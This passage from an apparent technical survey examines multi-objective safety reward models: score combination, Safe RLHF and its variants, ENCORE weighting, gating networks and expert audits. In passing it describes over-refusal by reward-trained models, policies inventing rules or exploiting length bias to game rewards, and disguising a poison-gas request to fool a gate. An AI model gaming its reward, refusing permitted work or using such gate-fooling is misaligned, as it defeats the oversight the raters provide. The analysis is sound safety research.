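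Separately trained quantiles can also cross, so that the predicted 10% quantile is higher than the 20% one. Wang, He and colleagues avoid this with a diffusion head, a small network that turns random noise into a set of scores. Running it 32 times gives 32 samples from the predicted distribution. When they discarded the 30% of harmlessness comparisons where the two responses' samples overlapped most, accuracy rose from 74.0% to 78.5%. An operator could have a person judge the discarded cases.

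The shape of the distribution is less reliable. On a general helpfulness dataset, the head's samples fell into separate groups for 63% of responses that polarised people, but also for 38% of responses whose human ratings differed by at most one point out of four.

### What to start from and how much to train

Dorka started from FsfairX, an ordinary single-score reward model, and trained only the new heads. Wang, He and colleagues did the same. With the shared model frozen, a team can compute every hidden state once and reuse it. The hidden states for 569,000 examples, at 4,096 numbers each, take up less than 5 gigabytes. Adding a head also leaves the existing scores unchanged, which matters to an operator who has already tested thresholds for them.

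A frozen model limits the heads to what its hidden state already contains, and new heads don't always improve on the original one. FsfairX averaged 64.3 over several benchmarks with its own single output. ArmoRM, built on the same model, averaged 62.3, and the diffusion version averaged 66.2. Training a probe for each safety dimension, as described earlier, is a quick way to check whether a frozen model is good enough.

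Wen and colleagues started from a chat model and trained it with LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices to a model and leaves its original weights unchanged. They trained on 7,853 preference pairs and 13,802 scored responses, which took about 20 hours on eight GPUs. Wang, Zhu and colleagues first updated the whole model for one pass through the data, teaching it to write its verdicts as text, and then froze it and trained the heads.

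None of these safety studies compares frozen and full training on the same data. A reasonable approach is to start with frozen training and move to LoRA only if a head stays weak despite plenty of labels. Any change to the shared model can shift every score, so the team would then have to retest all the heads. If the rater will serve as a reward for reinforcement learning, Malik and colleagues' results support starting from a model of the same lineage as the policy.

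### Signs of trouble

A head may learn to detect bad responses in general instead of its own kind of harm. In an example from Gu and colleagues, a user asks which of two children in a picture is cleverer, and the response is "The left one." UniRM gives it a risk score of 0.95 for bias, which seems reasonable, but also 0.64 for legality, although the answer breaks no obvious law.

One way to check whether two heads measure different things is to compare the correlation between their scores with the correlation between the human labels for the same responses. If the scores correlate at 0.9 and the labels at 0.4, the heads are probably measuring the same thing. A more direct test is to make a small edit to a response and score it again. Adding a stranger's home address to a harmless answer should lower the privacy score and barely change the hate score. Adding a few sentences that contain no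 information should change neither score, and if it does, the heads are responding to length.

A penalty on similar weight vectors doesn't prevent the heads' scores from correlating. Suppose a hidden state has two independent entries with variances of 9 and 1. Two heads with weights $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$ have no overlap by UniRM's measure. Their scores have a covariance of $9 - 1 = 8$ and a variance of 10 each, so they still correlate at 0.8.

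Other heads give nearly the same output for every response. This is easy to miss when a harm is rare, because the loss and the calibration error can both look excellent. At a harm rate of 1%, always predicting 1% gives an average cross-entropy of only 0.056. Testers should report AUC for each head, along with the share of unsafe responses it catches. The usual causes are too few unsafe labels or a mistake in the mask, and counting the labels that reach each head during training will often show which.

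## Combining the scores with fixed weights or limits

A model with separate heads for privacy, hate and dangerous advice has to combine their scores into one number to rank responses or serve as a reward. The formula it uses determines how much good scores on some rules can make up for a bad score on another.

### Four ways to combine ten scores

Suppose a user asks who writes a popular local food blog. Response A is friendly and well written but includes the blogger's home address. Response B is clumsily written but harmless. A rater with ten heads, one for each rule, gives A 0.05 on privacy and 0.98 on each of the other nine rules, and gives B 0.85 on all ten.

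| Way of combining | A | B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal average | 0.89 | 0.85 | A |
| Weight of 0.30 on privacy, the rest shared equally | 0.70 | 0.85 | B |
| Minimum | 0.05 | 0.85 | B |
| Limit: 0 if any score is under 0.30, otherwise the average | 0 | 0.85 | B |

The equal-weight average is higher for the response with the address, because one violation can lower an average of ten scores by at most 0.1. A longer list of rules reduces the effect of a violation further. Ten more rules on which A scores 0.98 would raise its average to 0.93.

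Tuned weights can fix the problem for privacy, since any privacy weight above 0.14 puts B ahead. But the weights add up to 1, so at most seven of the ten rules can have a weight that large. No set of weights would catch an equally severe violation on every rule.

Taking the minimum score catches a violation of any rule, but it is very sensitive to errors. If each head has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.1, a response that deserves 0.9 on all ten rules will have a minimum of about 0.75 on average. A response with five violations can also get the same total as a response with one, and a rule irrelevant to the prompt can determine the total.

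A limit applies only to the rules an operator chooses, and the average still ranks the responses that pass. *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026) uses a similar override to train a model that looks up safety rules before answering. A safe answer to a harmful prompt earns up to 1.5 points, and each retrieval fault subtracts 0.4. If the model invents rules and presents them as retrieved, the total reward is 0, however safe the answer is. An override like this should give the lowest possible reward. If other penalties can push the total below 0, the model may learn to invent rules to avoid them.

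False alarms add up when there are many limits. If each of ten heads wrongly puts 1% of safe responses under its limit, and the errors are independent, the rater rejects 9.6% of safe responses. It therefore makes sense to reserve limits for the few harms that no other score should offset. Limits also need to be combined with a helpfulness score. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), on a family of safety classifiers, warns that a reward for safety alone may teach a model to refuse every query. Its hybrid reward adds a helpfulness score and a check for refusals.

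### Safe RLHF

In 2023, Dai and colleagues built a limit into the training objective itself. Their reward model $R$ learned from comparisons of helpfulness, with the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss. A separate cost model $C$ learned from comparisons of harmfulness and from safety labels, with a loss of three terms:

$$L_C = -\log\sigma(C_w - C_l) - \log\sigma(s_w C_w) - \log\sigma(s_l C_l)$$

Here $w$ marks the more harmful response in a pair and $l$ the less harmful one, and $s$ is $+1$ for a response labelled harmful and $-1$ for one labelled harmless. Suppose the first response is labelled harmful and has a cost of 2, while the second is labelled harmless and has a cost of −1. The comparison term is 0.05, and the terms for the harmful and harmless responses are 0.13 and 0.31, for a total of 0.49. If both costs were 5 points higher, the comparison term would still be 0.05, but the term for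 the harmless response would rise to 4.02, which is how the safety labels fix the position of zero on the cost scale.

Ideally, the policy would never write a response with a cost above zero. Reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that for every possible response, so the team limited the average cost instead:

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}[R] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[C] + d \le 0$$

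The value of $d$ was 0 in the first of three training rounds. In the other two it was 3, which required an average cost of −3 or lower.

To enforce the limit, they used a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$, a weight on the cost that changes during training. At any moment, the policy in effect learns from the reward

$$\frac{R - \lambda C}{1 + \lambda}$$

together with the usual KL penalty. After each step, the multiplier changes according to

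$$\ln \lambda_{\text{new}} = \ln \lambda + \alpha\, \lambda\, \big(\mathbb{E}[C] + d\big).$$

In the third round, $\lambda$ started at 1 and the learning rate $\alpha$ was 0.04. An average cost of −1, which is 2 points over the limit, would raise $\lambda$ to 1.08 in one update. An average cost of −5 would lower it to 0.92 and shift the emphasis back to helpfulness.

Despite the limit, a high reward can still offset the harm in an answer. Suppose a harmful answer has a reward of 6 and a cost of 4, and a refusal has −3 for both. With $\lambda = 1$, the harmful answer scores 1 and the refusal 0. With $\lambda = 2$, the harmful answer scores −0.67 and the refusal 1. The refusal scores higher only if the average cost has been high enough for long enough to raise $\lambda$.

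The results are now mainly of historical interest, because the starting model was Alpaca-7B and the training covered only single-turn conversations. Human labelers judged 53.1% of the starting model's responses to the team's own evaluation prompts harmful, compared with 2.5% after the three rounds. The model's Elo rating, a score based on wins and losses in human comparisons, rose by 364 points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness. These gains mean people would prefer the final model's answer to the original's about 89% of the time for helpfulness and 80% for harmlessness.

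Dai and colleagues also trained policies with the fixed reward $R - \nu C$, trying seven values of $\nu$ from 0.01 to 100. Very high and very low values improved one aim but worsened the other. Even the moderate values of 1 and 2 gave less improvement than Safe RLHF in GPT-4 evaluations. These results don't show that a changing weight is inherently better, because if $\lambda$ settles at some value, a fixed weight of that size should in theory lead to a similar policy, and the seven values may have missed it. The practical advantage of Safe RLHF is that the operator chooses an acceptable average cost and the algorithm finds the weight.

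### Limits on every response, or on the worst ones

A limit on the average cost lets very safe responses offset unsafe ones. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) calls this safety compensation. In the paper's example, two responses have costs of −10 and 5. The average is −2.5, so the pair satisfies a limit of zero although the second response is unsafe.

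The RePO method replaces the cost in the penalty with $\max(C, 0)$, so being safer than required doesn't raise a response's score. The multiplier can only rise, up to a fixed maximum. While the multiplier is low, a large enough reward can still outweigh a small cost, but other responses can no longer cancel that cost.

| Starting model | Method | Average cost | Safe, by cost model | Safe, by GPT-4 | Change in helpfulness score |
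|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −12.5 | 90.6% | 51.2% | −0.71 |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | −13.9 | 96.1% | 72.0% | +1.01 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Safe RLHF | −6.9 | 76.7% | 45.9% | −1.20 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | RePO | −12.4 | 91.5% | 68.6% | +0.16 |

The Safe RLHF models show the problem. On Llama, the average cost was far below zero, but almost a quarter of the responses were unsafe. The Llama comparison is also fairer than the Alpaca one, because Peng and colleagues trained both Llama models themselves but used Dai and colleagues' released Safe RLHF model for Alpaca. The cost model used to calculate the first set of safety figures was also used in training, which may explain part of the gap between those figures and GPT-4's. The two sets of figures also came from different test prompts.

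Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, compare the policy's whole range of costs with that of its starting model. Let $Q(q)$ be the cost that a share $q$ of responses stay below. The training constraint is

$$\int_0^1 w(q)\,\big(Q_{\text{ref}}(q) - Q_{\text{new}}(q)\big)_+\, dq \;\ge\; \kappa,$$

where $(\cdot)_+$ turns negative values into zero and $w$ sets how much each part of the range counts. An operator who worries most about rare disasters can put all the weight on the highest costs.

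The team trained Qwen2.5-3B this way with three random seeds. The cost model rated 97% of responses safe with all the weight on the worst costs and 92% with equal weight on the whole range, compared with 93% for Safe RLHF. On HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts not used in training, GPT-4o-mini judged the worst-cost version less harmful than Safe RLHF 28.6% of the time, more harmful 24.9% of the time, and equally harmful otherwise. The win and loss rates varied by about 7 points between seeds, so this is little evidence of a difference. The worst-cost version was less helpful than Safe RLHF.

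The constraint counts improvements but ignores deterioration. Suppose the starting model gives two responses with costs of −1 and 4, and the new policy gives two with costs of −21 and 9. With equal weights, the left-hand side is $(20 + 0)/2 = 10$, which satisfies the value of $\kappa$ that Chittepu and colleagues used, although the worse response has become more harmful. They acknowledge that their guarantee holds only if no part of the range gets worse, and report that such reversals typically shrink towards zero during training. Putting the weight on the highest costs also reduces the risk.

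Other papers change different parts of Safe RLHF. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) adds a statistical guarantee that the trained policy meets the limit on average cost. The guarantee applies to the cost model's scores, so it doesn't cover harms that the cost model misses. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) trades off reward against cost while the language model generates text, without changing the model's weights.

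### ENCORE

Safe RLHF balances only two scores, but a model with ten heads needs ten weights. A search in steps of 0.1 would have to test 92,378 combinations that sum to 1, and a team that picked the best one on a benchmark would be tuning the weights to that benchmark. *ENCORE* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes setting the weights from the ratings alone, without a search or further training.

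They used GPT-4 to help choose ten of the 100 rules written for RAMO, which several of the same researchers had developed. They then had Llama3-70B rate both responses in about 70,000 preference pairs from HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, which takes about 1.4 million ratings. For each rule, they measured how often the response that people preferred had the higher rating. They also calculated the entropy of the ratings,

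$$H = -\sum_z p(z) \ln p(z),$$

where $p(z)$ is the share of responses with rating $z$. Entropy is zero if every response gets the same rating and highest if all ratings are equally common.

Rules with higher entropy were less accurate, with a correlation of −0.96 on the PKU data, −0.84 on HH-RLHF and −0.93 on the two combined. In the extended version of the paper, Li and colleagues also report a correlation of −0.94 when a smaller Llama model rated 170,000 HH-RLHF examples, and −0.89 when they doubled the number of rules.

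ENCORE therefore gives high-entropy rules less weight:

$$w_k = \frac{e^{-H_k/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{-H_j/\tau}}, \qquad \tau = 2$$

For three rules with entropies of 0.5, 1 and 2, the exponentials are 0.78, 0.61 and 0.37. Dividing each by their sum gives weights of 0.44, 0.35 and 0.21. A larger $\tau$ makes the weights more equal, and a smaller one concentrates them on the lowest-entropy rules.

This weighting is fairly mild. If the ratings take eleven values from 0 to 1, entropy can't exceed 2.40, so the largest weight is at most 3.3 times the smallest.

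### What the benchmark scores show

The table gives RewardBench safety results, with the number of correct pairs in brackets. The gating network sets the weights separately for each prompt. The last row gives the RAMO team's reported scores for the released Skywork-8B model.

| Model | Do Not Answer | XSTest Should Respond | Safety score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single head, retrained | 80.8% (110) | 60.0% (150) | 82.7 (612) |
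| Ten heads, equal weights | 79.4% (108) | 70.4% (176) | 85.5 (633) |
| Ten heads, gating network | 77.2% (105) | 73.6% (184) | 86.0 (637) |
| Ten heads, ENCORE | 91.9% (125) | 72.4% (181) | 88.5 (655) |
| Skywork-8B as released | 77.2% (105) | 96.4% (241) | 92.7 (686) |

ENCORE ranks 18 more pairs correctly than the gating network. It gets 20 more right on Do Not Answer and one more on Refusals Dangerous, but three fewer on Should Respond. The lead therefore depends on Do Not Answer, whose 136 prompts all call for a refusal. Since the weighting is mild, many of those pairs probably had nearly equal scores already. Other changes to the weights also had a large effect on this subset. Averaging five randomly chosen rules gave 87.5%, only six pairs behind ENCORE.

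The single-head model learned from preference labels, while the ten heads learned from Llama3-70B's ratings. The difference of almost 6 points between them could therefore come from the labels as much as from the number of heads.

A bigger concern is that all the retrained models did worse than the model family they started from. Liu and colleagues published two versions of Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B. The original scored 90.6 on safety, and the version trained on cleaned data scored 92.7. ENCORE is 2.1 points below the original and 4.2 below the cleaned-data version. In the AAAI text, Li and colleagues cite the Skywork paper without naming a version and don't explain the drop.

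Nearly all of the drop is from over-refusal. ENCORE gets 60 fewer of the 250 harmless prompts right than the cleaned version does. A single-head model that started from Llama instead of Skywork preferred the refusal on 216 of those prompts, so the training data probably pushed the models towards refusals. The learning rate may have contributed too, at ten times the rate Liu and colleagues used for their 8-billion-parameter model. The drop is one more reason to keep a good reward model frozen at first when adding heads, and to score it beforehand for comparison.

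Li and colleagues also tested ENCORE on FsfairX and report a safety score of 83.1, but the subset scores in that row average 87.3. The extended version lists the same subset scores for a different experiment, in which the team averaged the five lowest-entropy rules on the Skywork-based model. One of the two rows is probably a copying error, so the FsfairX result is weak evidence that the method works on other models.

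### Entropy and information

Entropy describes how spread out a rule's ratings are. It doesn't depend on which response in a pair got which rating, so it can't measure how good the rule is. The table shows the difference using four invented rules. The last column is each rule's weight before it is divided by the total.

| Rule | Entropy | Pairs ranked correctly | $e^{-H/2}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives every response 1 | 0 | None, all tied | 1.00 |
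| Gives 0.9 to the preferred response and 0.1 to the other | 0.69 | All | 0.71 |
| Gives 0.9 or 0.1 at random | 0.69 | A quarter, with half tied | 0.71 |
| Uses ten ratings equally often, always one step higher for the preferred response | 2.30 | All | 0.32 |

The constant rule gets the most weight, and the fine-grained perfect rule gets the least. The random rule gets the same weight as a rule that never makes a mistake.

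In the extended version, Li and colleagues discuss constant ratings, where a rule gives every response the same score. They consider this unlikely with a capable language model, and argue that if it happened, it might reflect a confident judgment that all the responses satisfy the rule. Even if so, the rule would be useless for choosing between them. It wouldn't harm the ranking, though, because it would add the same amount to every score. A nearly constant rule is more dangerous. If a rule gives 99% of responses a 1 and the rest, chosen at random, a 0, its entropy is only 0.06, so it gets close to the maximum weight and its rare mistakes have a large effect.

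The paper's theorem doesn't close this gap, because it assumes that a high-entropy rule guesses at random. It states that a "maximally entropic" rule will keep a weight near zero if all the weights start near zero and are trained with the Bradley–Terry loss. But it defines such a rule as one that doesn't rate correct responses higher than incorrect ones, so the proof only shows that a useless rule gets almost no weight, whatever its entropy. The AAAI version adds a remark that entropy is a "smooth proxy for informativeness", again without a proof.

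The proof also counts against ENCORE's own formula. The gradient for a rule's weight is a sum over pairs of responses, and each term contains the difference between the rule's ratings of the two responses. If a rule rates every response the same, every difference is zero, so training would leave its weight at zero, but ENCORE gives it the largest weight.

One possible explanation for the correlation of −0.96 is that high-entropy rules are often irrelevant to the conversation. One rule that Li and colleagues single out for its high entropy is "The response should condemn violence." A good recipe doesn't condemn violence, and it's unclear what score between 0 and 1 it should get. The rating prompt didn't allow Llama3-70B to answer that a rule was irrelevant, an option that the RAMO team had found necessary. If irrelevance is the cause, adding that option would be a more direct remedy than changing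 the weights.

The reported trend could also depend on how ties were counted. If a rule gives 90% of responses the same rating, at least 80% of the pairs must be tied. The paper's formula counts a pair as correct only if the preferred response is rated strictly higher, so such a rule could be at most 20% accurate. Very low entropy should therefore go with low accuracy, the opposite of the reported trend. The ten rules may all have had enough entropy to avoid this problem. But if the code counted ties as correct, low-entropy rules would look accurate because they produce more ties. Anyone repeating the analysis should report ties separately.

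A team with human preference labels can freeze the heads and fit the ten weights to the labels, instead of using entropy as a substitute for accuracy. Fitting them with the Bradley–Terry loss amounts to logistic regression on the score differences. Li and colleagues had about 70,000 labelled pairs but don't report how fitted weights compare with entropy-based ones. Fitted weights would still be unreliable for rare harms. If only one pair in a thousand involves a leaked home address, the privacy weight depends on about 70 pairs, and a limit set by hand is safer.

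## Gating networks and mixtures of experts

Safety should count for a lot when a user asks how to make poison gas and for very little when a user asks for help with an integral. A single fixed set of weights has to compromise between the two, so a gating network, or gate, computes new weights for each prompt.

### How ArmoRM sets its weights

In *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) built ArmoRM on the single-score model FsfairX. They kept the language model frozen while adding the other parts in stages.

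The reward model starts with 19 linear heads. Five predict HelpSteer's ratings, five predict UltraFeedback's, five predict code quality, and three predict overall scores from other datasets. Only one concerns safety, and it was trained on the safe or unsafe labels in BeaverTails. The researchers rescaled all ratings to run from 0 to 1 and fitted the heads by regression on a CPU, using saved hidden states. They kept near-duplicates, such as the two helpfulness heads, because human annotators had rated HelpSteer and GPT-4 had rated UltraFeedback.

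Most of the heads gave longer responses higher scores. The gate's weights can't be negative, so no choice of weights could have cancelled this bias. The team therefore subtracted some of the verbosity head's score from every other score:

$$r_i' = r_i - \lambda_i\, r_{\text{verbose}}$$

Each $\lambda_i$ was chosen so that the corrected score had zero rank correlation with verbosity on UltraFeedback. With Pearson correlation, $\lambda_i$ would equal $\rho\,\sigma_i/\sigma_v$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the original score and the verbosity score, and $\sigma_i$ and $\sigma_v$ are their standard deviations. If $\rho$ is 0.6, $\sigma_i$ is 0.20 and $\sigma_v$ is 0.15, then $\lambda_i$ is 0.8. Two responses that both score 0.70 for helpfulness, but 0.30 and 0.60 for verbosity, would then have corrected helpfulness scores of 0.46 and 0.22.

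The correction removes the link with length on average, but not for every kind of prompt. A careful partial answer to a sensitive question is usually longer than a refusal, so the correction could favour the refusal.

The gate takes the hidden state of the prompt's last token, which the model computes anyway on its way to the response. Three hidden layers of 1,024 units turn it into 19 weights that are non-negative and add up to 1. The final score is

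$$R(x,y) = \sum_{i=1}^{19} g_i(x)\, r_i'(x,y).$$

To train the gate, the team used about a million preference pairs from ten datasets and the Bradley–Terry loss with a scaling factor $\beta$:

$$L = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(R_c - R_r)\big)$$

The factor is necessary because weighted averages of scores between 0 and 1 lie close together. Without it, a gap of 0.02 would mean a 50.5% chance that people prefer the higher-scoring response, compared with 88% at the factor's starting value of $\beta = 100$.

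ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench and 92.2 on its safety section, compared with 83.6 and 87.8 for FsfairX. But Wang, Xiong and colleagues didn't test fixed weights on the same heads, so the gain could come from the heads and their training data rather than from the gate.

### A dangerous prompt and a harmless one

Suppose a reward model has three heads, for safety, helpfulness and correctness. One user asks how to make poison gas at home, and the gate sets the weights to 0.80, 0.10 and 0.10. Another asks how far a cannonball will fly, and the gate sets them to 0.05, 0.35 and 0.60. The safety head scores the correct cannonball solution slightly lower because it mentions gunpowder.

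| Response | Safety | Helpfulness | Correctness | Equal weights | Gated score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas: full instructions | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.62 | 0.22 |
| Gas: refusal | 0.98 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.85 |
| Cannonball: correct solution | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| Cannonball: polite wrong answer | 0.99 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.38 |

With equal weights, the gas instructions score higher than the refusal. Using the gas prompt's weights for every prompt would fix that, but the wrong cannonball answer would then score higher than the right one. The gate ranks both pairs correctly because it sets the weights separately for each prompt.

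Fixed weights of 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25 would also give the same ranking, though with smaller gaps (0.19 and 0.14, compared with 0.63 and 0.51). Ranking requires a gate only when no single set of weights works, which is less common than one would expect from the argument for gating.

### What a gate can get wrong

If the user disguises the request for poison gas as a chemistry exercise and the gate gives it the cannonball weights, the instructions score 0.86 and the refusal 0.42, even though every head gives the same scores as before. An attacker can therefore get the instructions rated above the refusal by fooling the gate alone.

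The gate can also fail on a harmless prompt, because it does not receive the response. A question about who writes a food blog does not suggest that the answer will contain a home address, so the gate has no basis for giving privacy much weight.

The gate may also produce poor weights for prompts unlike its training data. The weights always add up to 1, even for unfamiliar prompts, so they don't show when the gate is unreliable. A minimum weight for safety limits the resulting errors. With a minimum of 0.40, and the other two weights reduced in proportion, the refusal in the disguised case again scores highest and the cannonball answers stay in the right order. For the worst harms, an operator can apply a limit to the safety head's score, outside the gate.

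Gated scores are also hard to use with a single threshold. The gas instructions score 0.22 under one set of weights and 0.86 under another, and training on preference pairs doesn't correct this.

The gating weights do not necessarily explain a score. In the released model's documentation, *Absolute-Rating Multi-Objective Reward Model*, the example prompt asks for synonyms of "beautiful", yet code complexity has the largest weight, 0.199. The next largest in magnitude are verbosity at −0.109, which is negative because of the length correction, and instruction following at 0.079. The gate was trained only to rank pairs of responses, so it can use any head whose scores help with ranking, whatever the head's name.

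### Experts as separate models or internal parts

A design with a gate and several scoring parts is called a mixture of experts. In ArmoRM, each expert is a tiny head, but an expert can also be a whole model.

*DMoERM* (Quan, 2024) sorts conversations into five tasks, such as roleplay and chitchat, and sends each conversation to a reward model specific to its task, to avoid interference between tasks. A model trained only on roleplay ranked 56.7% of roleplay pairs correctly, compared with 52.0% for one trained on roleplay, chitchat and text creation together.

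Each task model contains five or six experts for separate qualities, such as empathy. The experts are small trainable additions to the same base. Quan trained the base on 60% of the task's preference pairs and the experts on labels from Ernie Bot, a commercial chatbot. Ernie Bot compared each pair twice, swapping the order of the responses, and Quan discarded inconsistent verdicts. Quan then used the remaining 40% of the pairs to train a small network to combine the experts.

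Roleplay accuracy rose from 56% after the first stage to 68% after the last. Some of that gain may come from the extra preference pairs and Ernie Bot's labels rather than the design. The data were more than 98% Chinese, and none of the five tasks was about safety. Training took about 80 GPU hours per task, eight times as many as for a single reward model, and the labels cost about $3,000.

For a safety rater, the design has two drawbacks compared with ArmoRM. If the outer gate picks the wrong task, the wrong model scores the response, whereas a mistake by ArmoRM's gate only changes the weights. The combining network also works on the experts' internal representations instead of their scores, so an operator can't see how much each quality counted.

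Experts can also be placed inside the language model's layers. *UMM-RM* (Fu and Xue, 2025) replaces parts of each chosen layer with eight copies. One copy is always active, with a weight of 0.75, and a gate picks two, four or six of the other seven for each token. These experts are meant to make the rater more robust. They don't produce scores, so none can represent a safety dimension.

Fu and Xue warn that a gate may keep choosing an expert that relies on something superficial, such as length, which a policy model could then exploit. They therefore averaged the experts into one ordinary model after training. In reinforcement learning with four active experts, the averaged model gave steadier results than the original mixture. But with six, the policy trained with the averaged model peaked and then declined, while the one trained with the original mixture generally kept improving. The reward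 models were weak. The best one built on a half-billion-parameter Qwen model ranked 50.8% of harmlessness pairs correctly, which is no better than guessing.

### Routing collapse

ArmoRM's heads learned from labelled ratings, but experts can also learn from preference pairs alone. In *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax*, Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026) put several linear heads on a frozen 3-billion-parameter reward model and trained them together with a gate. The data had no labels for what each head should specialise in, and with ordinary training the heads hardly specialised. On a set of Reddit questions, the gate gave all five experts almost equal weight on every prompt, and the experts' preferences had an average correlation of 0.59.

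The opposite failure is routing collapse, in which the gate sends every prompt to the same expert. An expert with slightly more weight learns faster, which can increase its weight further. Entropy is highest when the weights are equal, and measuring it for both single prompts and the weights averaged across prompts distinguishes the two failures. This table shows two experts and two prompts, with entropy scaled to a maximum of 1.

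| Pattern | Weights, prompt 1 | Weights, prompt 2 | Entropy per prompt | Entropy of average weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Collapsed | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Specialised | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0 | 1 |

Wang, Mu and colleagues added three terms to the training loss to get the last pattern:

$$L = L_{\text{pref}} + \lambda_1 H(\pi(x)) - \lambda_2 H(\bar\pi) + \lambda_3\, \overline{\operatorname{corr}(\Delta_i,\Delta_j)^2}$$

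Here $\pi(x)$ is the gate's weights for one prompt, $\bar\pi$ is their average over a batch, and $H$ is the scaled entropy. $\Delta_i$ is the difference between expert $i$'s scores for the two responses in a pair, and the last term penalises experts that agree too closely on it.

With all three terms, 85% of the prompts on which each expert had the most weight came from a single topic, compared with 61% under ordinary training. Experts were also 5.6 points more accurate than average on their own topic, while experts from ordinary training had no advantage on theirs. However, overall accuracy fell from 72.9% to 70.2%.

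When the team used the first term without the second, all six runs collapsed onto one expert. Their pair accuracy was between 70.2% and 71.4%, about the same as the 70.7% from a run with none of the three terms. A team therefore can't detect a collapse from pair accuracy and has to monitor the two entropies directly.

Even when experts specialise, the gate doesn't always give the most weight to the most accurate one. On academic questions, the most accurate expert was one that the gate used mainly for fiction. It was right 69.5% of the time but received 24% of the weight, while an expert that was right 65.8% of the time received 36%.

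The same team trained a 20-expert version on general preference data, and three of its experts attracted harmful requests. On the prompts where they had the most weight, these three beat the average expert by only 3 to 8 points, compared with 32 points for the expert on competition mathematics. The small gap could mean that every expert rated answers to harmful requests fairly well, or that none had learned much about such requests. Two of the three also had almost the same routing weights (correlation 0.96), so the model had fewer distinct safety experts than it seemed to.

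### Do the heads measure what their labels say?

A labelled safety head is useful to an auditor only if it measures safety. In 2026, an independent researcher posted an audit of ArmoRM on an online forum. The audit counted how often each head, on its own, gave the higher score to the response that the dataset marked as better. A head passed if it did so at least 65% of the time and the score gaps were large enough and statistically significant.

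| Test data | Pairs | Heads that passed |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 800 | 1 of 19 |
| RewardBench | 2,985 | 17 of 19 |
| HelpSteer2, overall quality | 799 | 18 of 19 |

The audit overstates the failure on HH-RLHF when it says only one head predicted human judgment above chance. With 800 pairs, the standard error is about 1.8 points, so three heads that failed with accuracies of 57%, 60% and 61% were also clearly better than guessing. Others were clearly worse, including helpfulness at 43% and verbosity at 39%.

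The researcher suspected that HH-RLHF was a poor test because its responses differ in many ways at once. HelpSteer2, in which people rated each response on five qualities, allowed a cleaner test. For the audit, the researcher selected pairs that differed by at least two points out of four on one quality and by at most one point on the others. On 200 pairs chosen for verbosity, the verbosity head was right 95% of the time. The complexity head, which was right 38% of the time on HH-RLHF, was right 86% of the time on HelpSteer2, though on only 35 pairs. The researcher concluded that whether a head looks valid depends on the test data as well as on the model.

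That conclusion is plausible, but the audit has several weaknesses:

- It used the first 800 pairs of HH-RLHF instead of a random sample. HH-RLHF has one part about helpfulness and another about harmlessness, and if the file lists one part first, the sample may come entirely from that part. On harmlessness pairs, the better response is often a short refusal, so low accuracy for helpfulness and verbosity would be expected.
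- Its head names don't match ArmoRM's. The audit reports results for safety, harmlessness, engagement, relevance and depth, but the published list has one safety head and none for the other four. The output that the audit calls "safety", which scored 52% on HH-RLHF and 85% on RewardBench, may be a different head. The names of the five HelpSteer heads do match.
- HelpSteer2 isn't entirely new to ArmoRM, whose heads for the same five qualities learned from the original HelpSteer.
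- The forum's automated screening rejected the post, citing a rule against text written with AI help. The code is public, so others can check the numbers.

The audit also found that 25 of the 171 pairs of heads had correlations above 0.7, although their weight vectors were nearly at right angles. On the 200 pairs that isolated helpfulness, the "safety" output was right 71% of the time and the helpfulness head 67%. The difference is only eight pairs, but it suggests that the heads partly measure the same general quality.

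A team auditing its own heads can avoid most of these problems by checking which output belongs to which label, sampling at random, and using pairs that differ on only one safety dimension.

### Judging experts by what they contribute

Experts trained only on preference pairs have no labels to show what each one does. The usual way to find out is to read the prompts on which an expert has the most weight. This identifies the expert's topic but not which responses it scores highly. For example, an expert that handles all the harmful requests might give higher scores to refusals or to responses that provide the harmful instructions.

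In August 2026, the team behind the 20-expert model proposed a different measure. In *Beyond Routing Weights*, Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026) multiply an expert's weight by the gap between its scores for the chosen response $y_c$ and the rejected one $y_r$:

$$\Delta c_k = \pi_k(x)\,\big[r_k(x,y_c) - r_k(x,y_r)\big]$$

This method is called Contribution-Contrast. The experts' contributions add up to the gap between the two responses' final scores, so they show which experts determined the result. For the poison-gas prompt above, safety contributes 0.74 to the refusal's lead, helpfulness −0.07 and correctness −0.04, for a total of 0.63. The same calculation works for labelled heads such as ArmoRM's.

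The team trained 20 linear experts on a frozen 3-billion-parameter model, using one general preference dataset and one from Reddit. They applied the sparsity, balance and diversity terms to the experts' contributions instead of the gate's weights. For each expert, they gave a language model the ten preference pairs with the largest contributions and asked it to describe what they had in common.

To compare ways of choosing examples, they ranked the Reddit pairs by three measures within the same trained model. The table shows averages over the top-ranked pairs for each expert.

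| Measure used to choose pairs | Expert agrees with whole model | Removing expert changes the result | Expert is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate's weight | 77.9% | 8.3% | 64.2% |
| Expert's score gap | 85.6% | 7.5% | 64.9% |
| Contribution | 93.4% | 7.9% | 78.9% |

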